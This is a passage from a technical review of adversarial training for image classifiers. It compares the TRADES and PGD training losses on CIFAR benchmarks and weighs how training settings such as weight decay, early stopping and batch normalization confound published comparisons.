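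$$\frac14\sum_{j,k} p_jp_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

In the first sum, the trainer treats the weights $p_jp_k$ and the attacked logits as constants, so it moves only the natural logits. In the second sum, the trainer treats $p$ as a constant, so it moves only the attacked logits. The decoupled loss has the same gradients as the KL divergence but not the same value. In the worked example, the decoupled loss is 1.18 and the KL divergence is 0.208.

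The squared error in the decoupled loss compares differences between logits, whereas Pang and colleagues compare probabilities, so the result does not mean that TRADES and its squared-error variant are nearly the same. The decoupled loss's squared error is closer to logit pairing, except that adding a constant to every logit does not change it. It also sends no gradient to the attacked prediction, which receives only the soft-label cross-entropy's gradient, $q - p$. The large gap between KL and squared error on saturated attacked predictions therefore remains.

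The weights in the first sum determine how much the natural prediction moves. The largest weight between two different classes is 0.14 for the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but about 0.005 for (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), so a confident natural prediction moves much less for the same difference in logits.

Cui and colleagues also studied knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. If the teacher is fixed and its prediction comes first in the KL divergence, the squared part has no effect, because it could only update the teacher. They changed the loss so that this part always contributes to training. In TRADES, one network makes both predictions, so both parts are already active.

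### Splitting one distance into two

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, argue that TRADES is easier to optimize than PGD training because it splits one large distance into two smaller ones. Their analysis uses Bregman divergences. Given a strictly convex function $\psi$, the Bregman divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the gap at $p$ between $\psi$ and its tangent at $q$:

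$$\Delta_\psi(p,q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \langle\nabla\psi(q),\,p-q\rangle$$

Choosing the negative entropy $\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ for $\psi$ gives the KL divergence, and choosing $\sum_i p_i^2$ gives the squared distance.

PGD training minimises the KL divergence from the label to the attacked prediction. Wu and colleagues prove that if a prediction Q lies on the straight line between P and R, then KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R) ≤ KL(P‖R). With two classes, the natural prediction lies between the label and the attacked prediction whenever the attack lowers the probability of the true class. The TRADES loss at β = 1 is the sum of the divergences from the label to the natural prediction and from the natural to the attacked prediction, so in this case it is at most the PGD training loss. For example, if the true class has probability 0.8 before the attack and 0.4 after it, the PGD training loss is 0.916 and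 the TRADES loss is 0.558.

However, a lower value does not make a loss easier to minimise, since halving any loss lowers its value without changing which network is best. The inequality can also fail with three classes. Suppose the first class is correct and an attack changes the predicted probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.299, 0.001). The PGD training loss on this image is 0.357, but the TRADES loss at β = 1 is 0.737.

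Wu and colleagues extended the idea by splitting the TRADES penalty again. They replaced the single divergence with two, one from the natural prediction to the prediction on the image that PGD reaches after two of its ten steps, and one from that prediction to the final attacked prediction. Their second method adds a reward for high entropy in the natural prediction, which discourages overconfidence. They motivated it by proving that, for two classes and under certain conditions, higher entropy gives a smaller KL penalty among networks that make the same decisions.

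The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, in percent, averaged over three runs. Wu and colleagues write λ for β.

| Loss | β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 9 | 79.42 | 48.53 |
| Split penalty | 12 | 80.31 | 49.41 |
| Entropy reward | 21 | 81.23 | 49.04 |
| Both | 30 | 81.40 | 49.49 |

Both changes improved clean and robust accuracy, but the experiments do not show that easier optimization was the reason. The split penalty stayed below the original one during training, but Wu and colleagues measured both on networks trained with the original penalty, so the comparison checks the inequality but not whether a network trains more easily on the split penalty. The choice of intermediate image also had no clear effect. Taking it from any of the first nine steps gave an accuracy between 48.46% and 49.41% under AutoAttack at β = 12.

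The benefit of splitting the penalty is less clear with squared error. Splitting it and raising β from 4 to 8 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.04% to 49.48% but reduced clean accuracy from 83.94% to 82.11%. Raising β alone might have produced a similar trade-off.

### Training on random labels

A more direct test of difficulty is whether training can reach a low loss. To study memorization, Dong and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so a network could fit the training images only by memorizing each one. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 against ten-step PGD at 8/255.

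On true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% natural and robust training accuracy. On random labels, PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES at β = 6 still reached 99.80% natural and 99.55% robust training accuracy. The TRADES network's clean test accuracy was 9.79%, about chance level, but its training accuracy proves that a network of this size can memorize the attacked images. A lack of capacity therefore does not explain why PGD training failed.

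The same contrast appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other network architectures and with perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, although TRADES did not quite reach 100% on SVHN. Dong and colleagues also tried larger networks, a one-step attack, and different optimizers and learning rates, but none of these made PGD training converge. It converged only when they reduced the perturbation to 1/255, and it failed at 2/255.

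TRADES appeared to learn in two stages. For about the first 25 epochs (passes through the training images), accuracy on natural images rose while robust accuracy did not. The gradient of the KL penalty was at first much smaller than the gradient of the natural loss, but later became larger. To compare PGD training with TRADES, Dong and colleagues wrote the PGD loss as the natural loss plus the difference penalty. Over the first 1,000 updates, the ratio of the penalty's gradient to the natural loss's gradient was consistently larger in PGD training than in TRADES. This is consistent with the KL penalty shrinking faster than the difference penalty as changes in prediction get smaller.

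Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the natural loss at weights $\theta$ and $g_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$ that of the adversarial loss. Assume that moving an image by a distance $d$ changes the gradient of its loss by at most $Kd$. Then for any two sets of weights,

$$\|g_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)-g_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)\|_2 \le \|g(\theta_1)-g(\theta_2)\|_2 + 2\epsilon K$$

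The proof uses the fact that each adversarial gradient lies within $\epsilon K$ of the natural gradient at the same weights. Even after a tiny weight update, the attack may produce a different image, so the bound allows the adversarial gradient to change by up to about $2\epsilon K$. It doesn't prove that such abrupt changes happen. It also doesn't show that TRADES is more stable, since a similar bound for TRADES needs a separate assumption about the KL gradient.

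Their measurements fill part of this gap. They moved the weights of an untrained network a short way in a random direction, ran the attack again and compared the gradients. The gradient of PGD training changed abruptly, while those of TRADES and the natural loss changed more smoothly. When the networks were trained on random labels, the gradients for the same images also changed direction more from one epoch to the next in PGD training. This instability accompanied the failure but may not have caused it.

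An intervention provides stronger evidence. Dong and colleagues trained on

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x,y) + \gamma\,\ell(x',y)$$

and gradually raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. This is the difference penalty with a β that grows during training. The network now converged on random labels, even though the loss at the end was that of PGD training. The obstacle was therefore the path from the initial weights, and the natural loss was enough to remove it without a KL penalty. The experiment is a causal test of adding the natural loss early. It does not isolate gradient stability, because the same change also lets the network learn easier images first.

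Random labels are an extreme case, and PGD training and TRADES both fit true labels without difficulty at a perturbation size of 8/255. The instability of PGD training may matter more under harsher conditions. With 80% of the labels randomly corrupted, PGD training again failed to converge. At 64/255, it failed even with true labels, while TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy.

### Conflict between natural and adversarial gradients

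Adding the natural loss helped in that experiment, but the two losses can also pull the weights in different directions. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, studied this in the weighted mixture of natural and adversarial loss. With $g_c$ as the gradient of the natural loss and $g_a$ as that of the adversarial loss, they measured conflict by

$$\mu = \|g_c\|_2\,\|g_a\|_2\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

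The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

This measure, $\mu$, combines the angle between the gradients with their lengths. Two gradients of length 1 at right angles give $\mu = 1$, while two directly opposed gradients of length 0.5 give only 0.5. Xue and colleagues included the lengths so that a small $\mu$ also indicates that both losses have nearly converged. A fall in $\mu$ therefore does not show that the gradients are better aligned. Xue and colleagues also prove an upper bound on $\mu$ that grows with the square of the perturbation size, but this does not show that the conflict itself must grow.

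Their method replaces the fixed average with a projection. A setting $\gamma$, typically 0.8 or 0.9, specifies how closely each update must follow the natural gradient. Let $\phi$ be the cosine between $g_a$ and $g_c$. If $\phi$ is at most $\gamma$, the update uses

$$g^* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|_2\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2}-\phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|_2\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\,g_c$$

This adds just enough of the natural gradient to bring the cosine between $g^*$ and $g_c$ up to $\gamma$. If $\phi$ is above $\gamma$, the update uses the natural gradient alone.

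The projection is equivalent to a mixture whose β changes at every step. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.8 and the gradients have equal length. If they are at right angles, the formula gives $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$, which has the same direction as the mixture with β ≈ 0.43. If their cosine is 0.5, β is about 0.60.

When $g_a = -g_c$, equal averaging gives a zero update and training stops. Xue and colleagues use this case to motivate their method, but their formula also gives zero here, so the method can help only when the gradients are not exactly opposed.

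In their experiments, the projection kept $\mu$ lower than half-half mixing and PGD training did, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with two network sizes. When they varied β for the mixture and $\gamma$ for the projection, most of the projection's points on CIFAR-10 had higher clean and adversarial accuracy. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

The robust accuracies are hard to trust, however. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, projection reached 86.59% clean accuracy and half-half mixing 82.39%. Under PGD, their accuracies were 74.42% and 47.03% at 8/255, and 70.33% and 38.77% at 32/255. Such small declines under an attack four times as large suggest that PGD was too weak to find many adversarial examples. AutoPGD, the adaptive version of PGD used in AutoAttack, reduced projection's accuracy to 63.01% at 8/255 and 44.55% at 32/255. Under targeted FAB, half-half mixing did better than projection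 at 24/255 and 32/255.

Replacing the average with the projection changes both the angle of the update and the effective β, so the results alone do not establish that less conflict caused the higher accuracy. A comparison with a mixture that followed the same schedule of β values without responding to the angle would help separate the two effects.

### Conflict between the penalty and classification

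A related problem with TRADES is that its penalty can move the natural prediction towards the attacked one. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied this problem mainly with a penalty on a network's internal features, the values it computes before the logits. Their basic loss adds this penalty to the natural and adversarial losses. The penalised distance, $D(h',h)$, is one minus the cosine between the attacked features $h'$ and the natural features $h$.

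For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradients of the penalty and of the classification losses had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06, and they had opposite signs for more than 40% of the network's weights. Waseda and colleagues call this gradient conflict and report that it persisted with larger batches, so it was not just noise from small samples. Two unrelated gradients would also have a cosine similarity near zero and opposite signs for about half of the weights, so these figures show that the penalty did not help classification but do not show that it strongly opposed it.

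They then ran a causal test of where the conflict comes from by separating the two directions in which the penalty acts. A stop-gradient operation, written $\mathrm{sg}$, treats a value as a constant during training. Minimising $D(h',\mathrm{sg}(h))$ moves only the attacked features towards the natural ones, and minimising $D(\mathrm{sg}(h'),h)$ moves only the natural features towards the attacked ones. The second part alone conflicted strongly with classification, while the first alone raised the cosine to 0.68.

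Waseda and colleagues tested whether the conflict lowers accuracy, along with a change to batch normalization. Natural and attacked images produce values with different averages and spreads, so shared normalization may suit neither. The changed method normalizes the two kinds of image separately during training and uses only the attacked images' normalization for testing. The table gives accuracy on natural images, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

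| Dataset and network | Neither change | Stop-gradient | Separate normalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93 / 46.50 | 82.47 / 45.21 | 84.35 / 47.96 | 85.51 / 49.30 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 88.27 / 47.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 67.04 / 22.25 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.70 / 20.72 | 61.82 / 19.76 | 62.72 / 24.32 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

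Removing the conflict did not reliably improve accuracy. In the first row, stop-gradient raised the cosine from 0.06 to 0.68 but lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Separate normalization improved both accuracies in every row, even where it left the conflict unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.1 points while the cosine fell from 0.03 to 0.01. Adding stop-gradient to separate normalization raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 5.2 points, but its effects on robustness were smaller and less consistent.

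Waseda and colleagues suggest that the two problems interact. Stop-gradient removes half of the penalty, so natural and attacked features drift further apart, which makes shared normalization less suitable. They measured a larger distance between the features, but the evidence for this part of the explanation is correlational. They have stronger evidence that normalization itself matters. In a network trained with their full method, using the natural images' normalization at test time raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%.

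They also found negative cosines between the gradients of the penalty and the natural loss in many layers of a network trained with TRADES. For TRADES, stopping the gradient through the natural prediction would remove the squared part of the decoupled KL loss and leave the soft-label cross-entropy. Waseda and colleagues tested stop-gradient together with separate normalization, an added adversarial loss and a swap of the two predictions in the KL divergence. The swap puts the attacked prediction first, so stop-gradient leaves the squared part instead of the cross-entropy.

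On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the modified loss raised clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62% and barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 48.54% to 48.58%. Removing stop-gradient gave 82.13% clean accuracy and 48.97% under AutoAttack, and returning to shared normalization gave 80.90% and 49.93%. Each component therefore raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness somewhat. The full method also changed the loss terms, so its gain over TRADES cannot be attributed to reduced gradient conflict alone.

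## Comparisons at fixed weights

The simplest experiments train networks with different losses on the same architecture and data, with β fixed at one or two values. In most of them, TRADES is more robust than PGD training. Its lead in accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from less than one percentage point to more than six, and much of that variation comes from how well each team trained its PGD baseline.

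### Four losses in one experiment

Wang and Wang trained models on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, half-half mixing and two versions of TRADES as baselines for their own method, Generalist. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both in percent.

| Loss | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.04 / 0.00 | 93.30 / 0.00 |
| PGD training | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.32 / 46.11 |
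| Half-half mixing | 87.84 / 40.06 | 89.27 / 44.81 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 83.91 / 48.20 | 85.11 / 52.19 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88 / 40.32 | 87.20 / 49.81 |
| Generalist | 89.09 / 46.07 | 91.03 / 52.91 |

On ResNet-18, half-half mixing and TRADES at β = 1 performed almost equally, differing by 0.04 points in clean accuracy and 0.26 points under AutoAttack. The KL divergence is often smaller than the difference penalty, as in the earlier worked example (0.208 against 0.560), so at β = 1 it can act like a difference penalty with a weight well below 1. This may explain why TRADES at β = 1 resembled half-half mixing rather than PGD training, even though it has the same loss as PGD training when natural predictions are certain and correct.

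On the larger network, TRADES at β = 1 no longer matched half-half mixing. It was 2.07 points less accurate on clean images and 5.00 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy, 87.20%, was now close to the 87.32% of PGD training. So even within one study, no fixed rule converts a TRADES weight into a difference-penalty weight.

The most informative comparisons between PGD training and TRADES in the table are the two pairs of networks with nearly equal clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 0.41 points lower with TRADES at β = 6 than with PGD training, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.83 points higher. On the WideResNet, TRADES at β = 1 was 0.12 points lower on clean accuracy and 3.70 points higher under AutoAttack. A different compromise between the two accuracies can hardly explain such gains. By comparison, moving from half-half mixing to PGD training on ResNet-18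 lowered clean accuracy by 3.52 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.31.

Taken alone, these results clearly favour TRADES. However, Wang and Wang used the test set to choose each network's checkpoint (the weights saved at one point in training), taking the one with the best compromise between clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD. Selecting on the test set tends to inflate the reported accuracies. Because the criterion includes clean accuracy, the chosen checkpoint can also be one where robust accuracy has already fallen below its peak.

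They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18:

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 60.10 | 23.87 |
| Half-half mixing | 60.84 | 19.17 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 59.93 | 23.72 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 60.18 | 23.22 |

The AutoAttack accuracy that puts PGD training ahead here is inconsistent with the same network's 21.98% under targeted AutoPGD. AutoAttack includes that attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack can be no higher than 21.98%. If the 21.98% is correct, TRADES at β = 6 led PGD training by at least 1.7 points. Half-half mixing gained less than a point of clean accuracy over PGD training and lost several points of robustness, a much worse trade-off than on CIFAR-10.

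### Eight ways to measure the error

Pang and colleagues' bounds on SCORE cover many losses. To choose among them, they ran PGD training on ResNet-18 with eight measures of the distance between the label and the prediction on the attacked input, each at three initial learning rates. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, in percent.

| Measure | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
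|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 75.91 / 52.16 | 77.98 / 52.74 | 78.45 / 51.13 |
| $\ell_1$ distance | 58.51 / 43.87 | 64.88 / 46.77 | 70.02 / 47.76 |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | 58.34 / 43.71 | 59.75 / 45.02 | 65.65 / 46.36 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 53.06 / 40.08 | 55.27 / 41.86 | 68.50 / 46.49 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 79.41 / 51.75 | 81.27 / 51.85 | 80.12 / 49.10 |
| KL divergence | 82.74 / 53.02 | 83.21 / 51.52 | 82.65 / 47.45 |
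| Squared $\ell_1$ distance | 79.87 / 50.96 | 81.49 / 52.00 | 81.26 / 47.51 |
| Squared error | 80.59 / 54.63 | 83.38 / 54.01 | 81.43 / 51.13 |

The first four measures are true distances, to which the original bound on SCORE applies directly, and they trained worst. Squaring the $\ell_1$ distance at a learning rate of 0.05 raised clean accuracy from 64.88% to 81.49%. Both versions rank any two predictions for the same image in the same order, but their gradients differ. With respect to the attacked probabilities, the gradient of the Euclidean distance has length 1 however wrong the prediction is, so an almost correct prediction produces as large a gradient as a badly wrong one. The gradient of squared error grows with the distance.

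Three of the four plain distances had their highest clean and robust accuracy at the lowest learning rate tried, so a still lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

How squared error compares with KL also depends on the learning rate. At 0.1, squared error was 1.61 points more robust than KL but 2.15 points less accurate on clean images. At 0.05, it was 2.49 points more robust and 0.17 points more accurate on clean images. Pang and colleagues later used 0.1 for KL and 0.05 for squared error. With those rates, squared error led by 0.99 points under PGD and 0.64 points on clean images.

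### Squared error against KL in repeated runs

Pang and colleagues then compared the two measures under AutoAttack, in both PGD training and TRADES at β = 6. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. In the clipped versions, they also thresholded the loss values, at 0.4 for PGD training and 0.3 for TRADES.

| Method | Measure | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | KL | 82.46 ± 0.41 | 48.39 ± 0.14 |
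| PGD training | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14 | 49.41 ± 0.27 |
| PGD training | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16 | 49.63 ± 0.17 |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 ± 0.12 | 49.14 ± 0.16 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05 | 49.44 ± 0.35 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14 | 49.57 ± 0.28 |

In PGD training, squared error raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.02 points, several times the variation between runs, and slightly lowered clean accuracy. In TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by 2.03 points, but the 0.30-point gain under AutoAttack was within the variation between runs. With squared error, PGD training and TRADES were equally robust, and TRADES was 1.37 points more accurate on clean images.

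The squared-error runs also differed from the KL runs in initial learning rate, 0.05 instead of 0.1, and in how checkpoints were chosen. Pang and colleagues kept the squared-error network with the highest validation accuracy under PGD on squared error, and the KL network with the highest validation accuracy under PGD on KL.

In the ablation, halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the PGD accuracy of KL training by 1.5 points, so the lower rate alone is unlikely to explain the greater robustness of squared-error PGD training. There is no such check for TRADES, but the same change in the ablation raised clean accuracy by 2.79 points with squared error and 0.47 with KL, so the learning rate may account for part of the TRADES gain in clean accuracy. A β of 6 also balances clean accuracy against robustness differently for squared error and KL, so another β for KL might have produced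 some of the same gain.

With KL, TRADES was only 0.75 points more accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack, and it was 0.99 points less accurate on clean images. This difference could be a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but such a trade-off could not explain the 3.83-point lead in Wang and Wang's experiment.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and perturbations of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, their TRADES networks at β = 6 reached 48.20% and 49.14% accuracy, a difference of 0.94 points, while their PGD-trained networks reached 44.37% and 48.39%, a difference of 4.02 points. The two studies therefore disagree about how far TRADES leads mainly because Wang and Wang's PGD baseline is weaker.

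A third ResNet-18 baseline supports this reading. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied how ordinary training settings affect robustness, mostly with PGD training. One of their PGD-trained networks reached 83.48% clean accuracy and 48.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.91% and 48.20% for Wang and Wang's TRADES network at β = 6. A well-tuned PGD baseline is thus about as good as the TRADES network that had seemed far superior.

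The larger networks show the same pattern. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports 87.38% clean accuracy and 51.93% under AutoAttack for a PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10, which is two layers deeper than the network Wang and Wang used. Wang and Wang's PGD-trained network has nearly the same clean accuracy but 46.11% under AutoAttack, 5.8 points less. For TRADES the difference is 1.6 points.

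The cause is hard to identify. One possible cause is the learning rate, which Wang and Wang give as 0.01 for ResNet-18. In the eight-loss ablation, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the PGD accuracy of KL training from 53.02% to 47.45%. But Wang and Wang also describe a weight decay seven times the usual one, which may offset the low learning rate. Their WideResNet baseline is also weak, even though they give its learning rate as 0.1. Their checkpoint rule is another possible cause.

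Generalist itself was similarly sensitive. On ResNet-18, raising the learning rate of the network it trains on attacked images from 0.01 to 0.1 increased clean accuracy from 89.09% to 90.12% but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.37% to 41.86%. This 4.5-point loss is larger than the 3.83-point lead that TRADES at β = 6 had over PGD training on the same architecture.

### Early stopping

Different stopping times affected comparisons from the start. The original TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. The original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues lowered the rate at epochs 100 and 150 and ran for 200 epochs without early stopping. Robust overfitting sets in after such a drop, so TRADES, by stopping one epoch later, avoided most of the overfitting that affected PGD training.

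"Bag of Tricks" tabulates the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Only TRADES and the later PGD training of Rice and colleagues stopped training early. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batches contained between 32 and 256 images, and weight decay took three different values. Comparing published accuracies therefore doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of these other settings.

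Rice and colleagues argued that PGD training with early stopping performs as well as the newer methods. Their PGD-trained network reaches 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for the published TRADES network. But their network, a WideResNet-34-20, is twice as wide as the TRADES network, so the result shows that early stopping makes PGD training competitive, but not that the two losses perform equally well on the same network.

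Early stopping also does not explain all the improvement that Rice and colleagues achieved. Their PGD training was much more robust than the original even without early stopping, according to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. This led Pang, Yang and colleagues to examine the remaining settings.

### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Weight decay shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update. PGD training and TRADES originally used a decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. On a WideResNet-34-10 with PGD training, raising the decay from 0.0001 to 0.0002 and then to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 48.72% and then 52.19%. Clean accuracy barely changed, staying between 85.87% and 86.14%.

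Networks with a smaller decay learned faster at first but overfit earlier. When Pang, Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, the larger decay still gave the most robust network, so its benefit is not just a delay in overfitting.

The second setting is how batch normalisation works during the attack. The network can use the current batch's mean and variance and update its stored averages at every attack step, or it can use the stored averages and leave them unchanged. With the first option, images from every intermediate step of PGD influence the averages later used for testing. TRADES used stored averages, while Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues used batch averages.

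Across six architectures with PGD training, switching from batch averages to stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.34 to +0.24 points. The original TRADES code therefore had a small advantage in clean accuracy that did not come from its loss.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports results for both losses under the same settings. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both in percent.

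| Network | Weight decay | Averages during attack | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0002 | Batch | 86.14 / 48.72 | 84.50 / 50.94 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | Batch | 86.07 / 52.19 | 84.04 / 53.83 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | Stored | 87.38 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 53.80 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0002 | Batch | 86.73 / 49.03 | 84.50 / 51.18 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | Batch | 86.97 / 53.26 | 85.87 / 54.22 |
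| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | Stored | 87.62 / 53.14 | 86.43 / 54.39 |

In every row, TRADES was 1.0 to 2.2 points more robust than PGD training and 1.1 to 2.2 points less accurate on clean images. With settings held equal, switching from PGD training to TRADES seems to lose about one point of clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained. A PGD-trained network with the same clean accuracy as a TRADES network might be just as robust.

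Weight decay mattered more than the loss. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 to 4.2 points for PGD training and by 2.9 to 3.0 points for TRADES. On the smaller network, PGD training with a decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 by more than a point. Using 0.0002 for both exaggerates the lead of TRADES, because the lower decay hurts PGD training more.

The tables also give a rough idea of the noise in single runs. Pang, Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES at perturbation sizes of 0.031 and 8/255 (about 0.0314). Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.84 points higher at the smaller size in one setting and 0.32 points lower in another. A half-point lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

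### Other changes as large as the choice of loss

Several simpler changes affect robust accuracy as much as changing the loss does. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target probability from the true class to the others. In PGD training on ResNet-18, a smoothing level of 0.3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 49.24% with almost no change in clean accuracy. On the WideResNet-34-10, a level of 0.2 raised it from 52.19% to 53.00%. These gains are similar to TRADES's 0.75-point lead over PGD training in the five-run comparison.

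Pang, Yang and colleagues suggest that label smoothing helps by making the network's confidence match its accuracy. TRADES also uses a softer target than the label for the attacked prediction, namely the natural prediction. This could explain part of its advantage, but testing that would require comparing TRADES with label-smoothed PGD training at equal clean accuracy.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, made a bigger difference. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum gave a PGD-trained ResNet-18 an accuracy of 48.51% under AutoAttack. Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, gave 44.04%, although its clean accuracy was 0.68 points higher. These results are for a learning rate lowered in steps, and Adam may do better with other schedules.

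### A comparison that separates the penalty from the attack

For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks with a common recipe. The base network was a WideResNet-28-10, trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. They used early stopping, testing each checkpoint against 40-step PGD on separate validation images. The final test combined two versions of AutoPGD with MultiTargeted, which attacks each wrong class in turn. On published networks, the test's results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

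PGD training averaged 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy over ten runs, while TRADES reached 82.74% and 51.91%. The 1.11-point gain in robust accuracy is almost five times the standard deviation of the PGD runs (0.23). Gowal and colleagues trained two networks with TRADES and reported the one with the higher validation accuracy. This gives TRADES a slight advantage, but much less than a point. The difference in clean accuracy is less certain because clean accuracy varied by 1.20 points between PGD runs.

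They took this as evidence against Rice and colleagues' claim that PGD training can match newer methods. MART, which treats correctly and incorrectly classified images differently, had 51.93% robust accuracy, almost the same as TRADES, but only 80.51% clean accuracy.

TRADES changes both the training loss used in PGD training and the quantity that the attack maximises. Gowal and colleagues varied the two separately. Their attack maximised the cross-entropy with the label, the KL divergence from the natural prediction, or the margin, which is the highest wrong-class output minus the true-class output. The last two columns show results with 500,000 additional pseudo-labelled images. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

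| Training loss | Attack maximises | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | Cross-entropy | 84.85 / 50.80 | 90.93 / 58.41 |
| Adversarial loss | KL divergence | 88.21 / 48.53 | 91.86 / 56.89 |
| Adversarial loss | Margin | 85.12 / 48.79 | 90.01 / 55.18 |
| TRADES loss | Cross-entropy | 83.01 / 52.76 | 89.12 / 58.98 |
| TRADES loss | KL divergence | 82.74 / 51.91 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
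| TRADES loss | Margin | 81.60 / 51.28 | 86.88 / 57.82 |

The first and fifth rows are ordinary PGD training and ordinary TRADES. With a cross-entropy attack, replacing the adversarial loss with the TRADES loss raised robust accuracy by 1.96 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.84. So the robustness of TRADES comes from its loss. In PGD training, switching the attack from cross-entropy to KL, which TRADES uses, lowered robust accuracy by 2.27 points and raised clean accuracy by 3.36.

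This fits the earlier example in which an attack on the KL divergence produced an image that lowered the true class's probability less. Such an image is a weaker training example for the adversarial loss.

Without extra images, training TRADES with the label-based attack gave 0.27 points higher clean accuracy and 0.85 points higher robust accuracy than training it with the other attack. With extra images, its robust accuracy was 0.47 points lower. These differences are small and come from comparing single networks, so they give no strong reason to prefer either attack.

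### Matching TRADES without changing the loss

PGD training has no adjustable weight when β is fixed at 1, but its perturbation size can still be changed. Gowal and colleagues used it to train models on slightly larger perturbations than those in the test attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 90.93 / 58.41 |
| PGD training, 8.8/255 | 82.13 / 51.65 | 90.16 / 58.72 |
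| PGD training, 9.6/255 | 83.60 / 51.81 | 89.39 / 58.77 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74 / 51.91 | 88.36 / 59.45 |

PGD training at 9.6/255 came within 0.10 points of TRADES in robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was 0.86 points higher. Given the noise in clean accuracy, the two networks are about equally good. The original 1.11-point lead of TRADES therefore reflects mainly a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. With extra images, TRADES was still 0.68 points ahead in robust accuracy but 1.03 points behind on clean images, which again looks like a tradeoff between the two.

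In unpublished results, Gowal and colleagues observed that TRADES did not benefit similarly from larger training perturbations. They suggested that its loss already balances robustness against clean accuracy.

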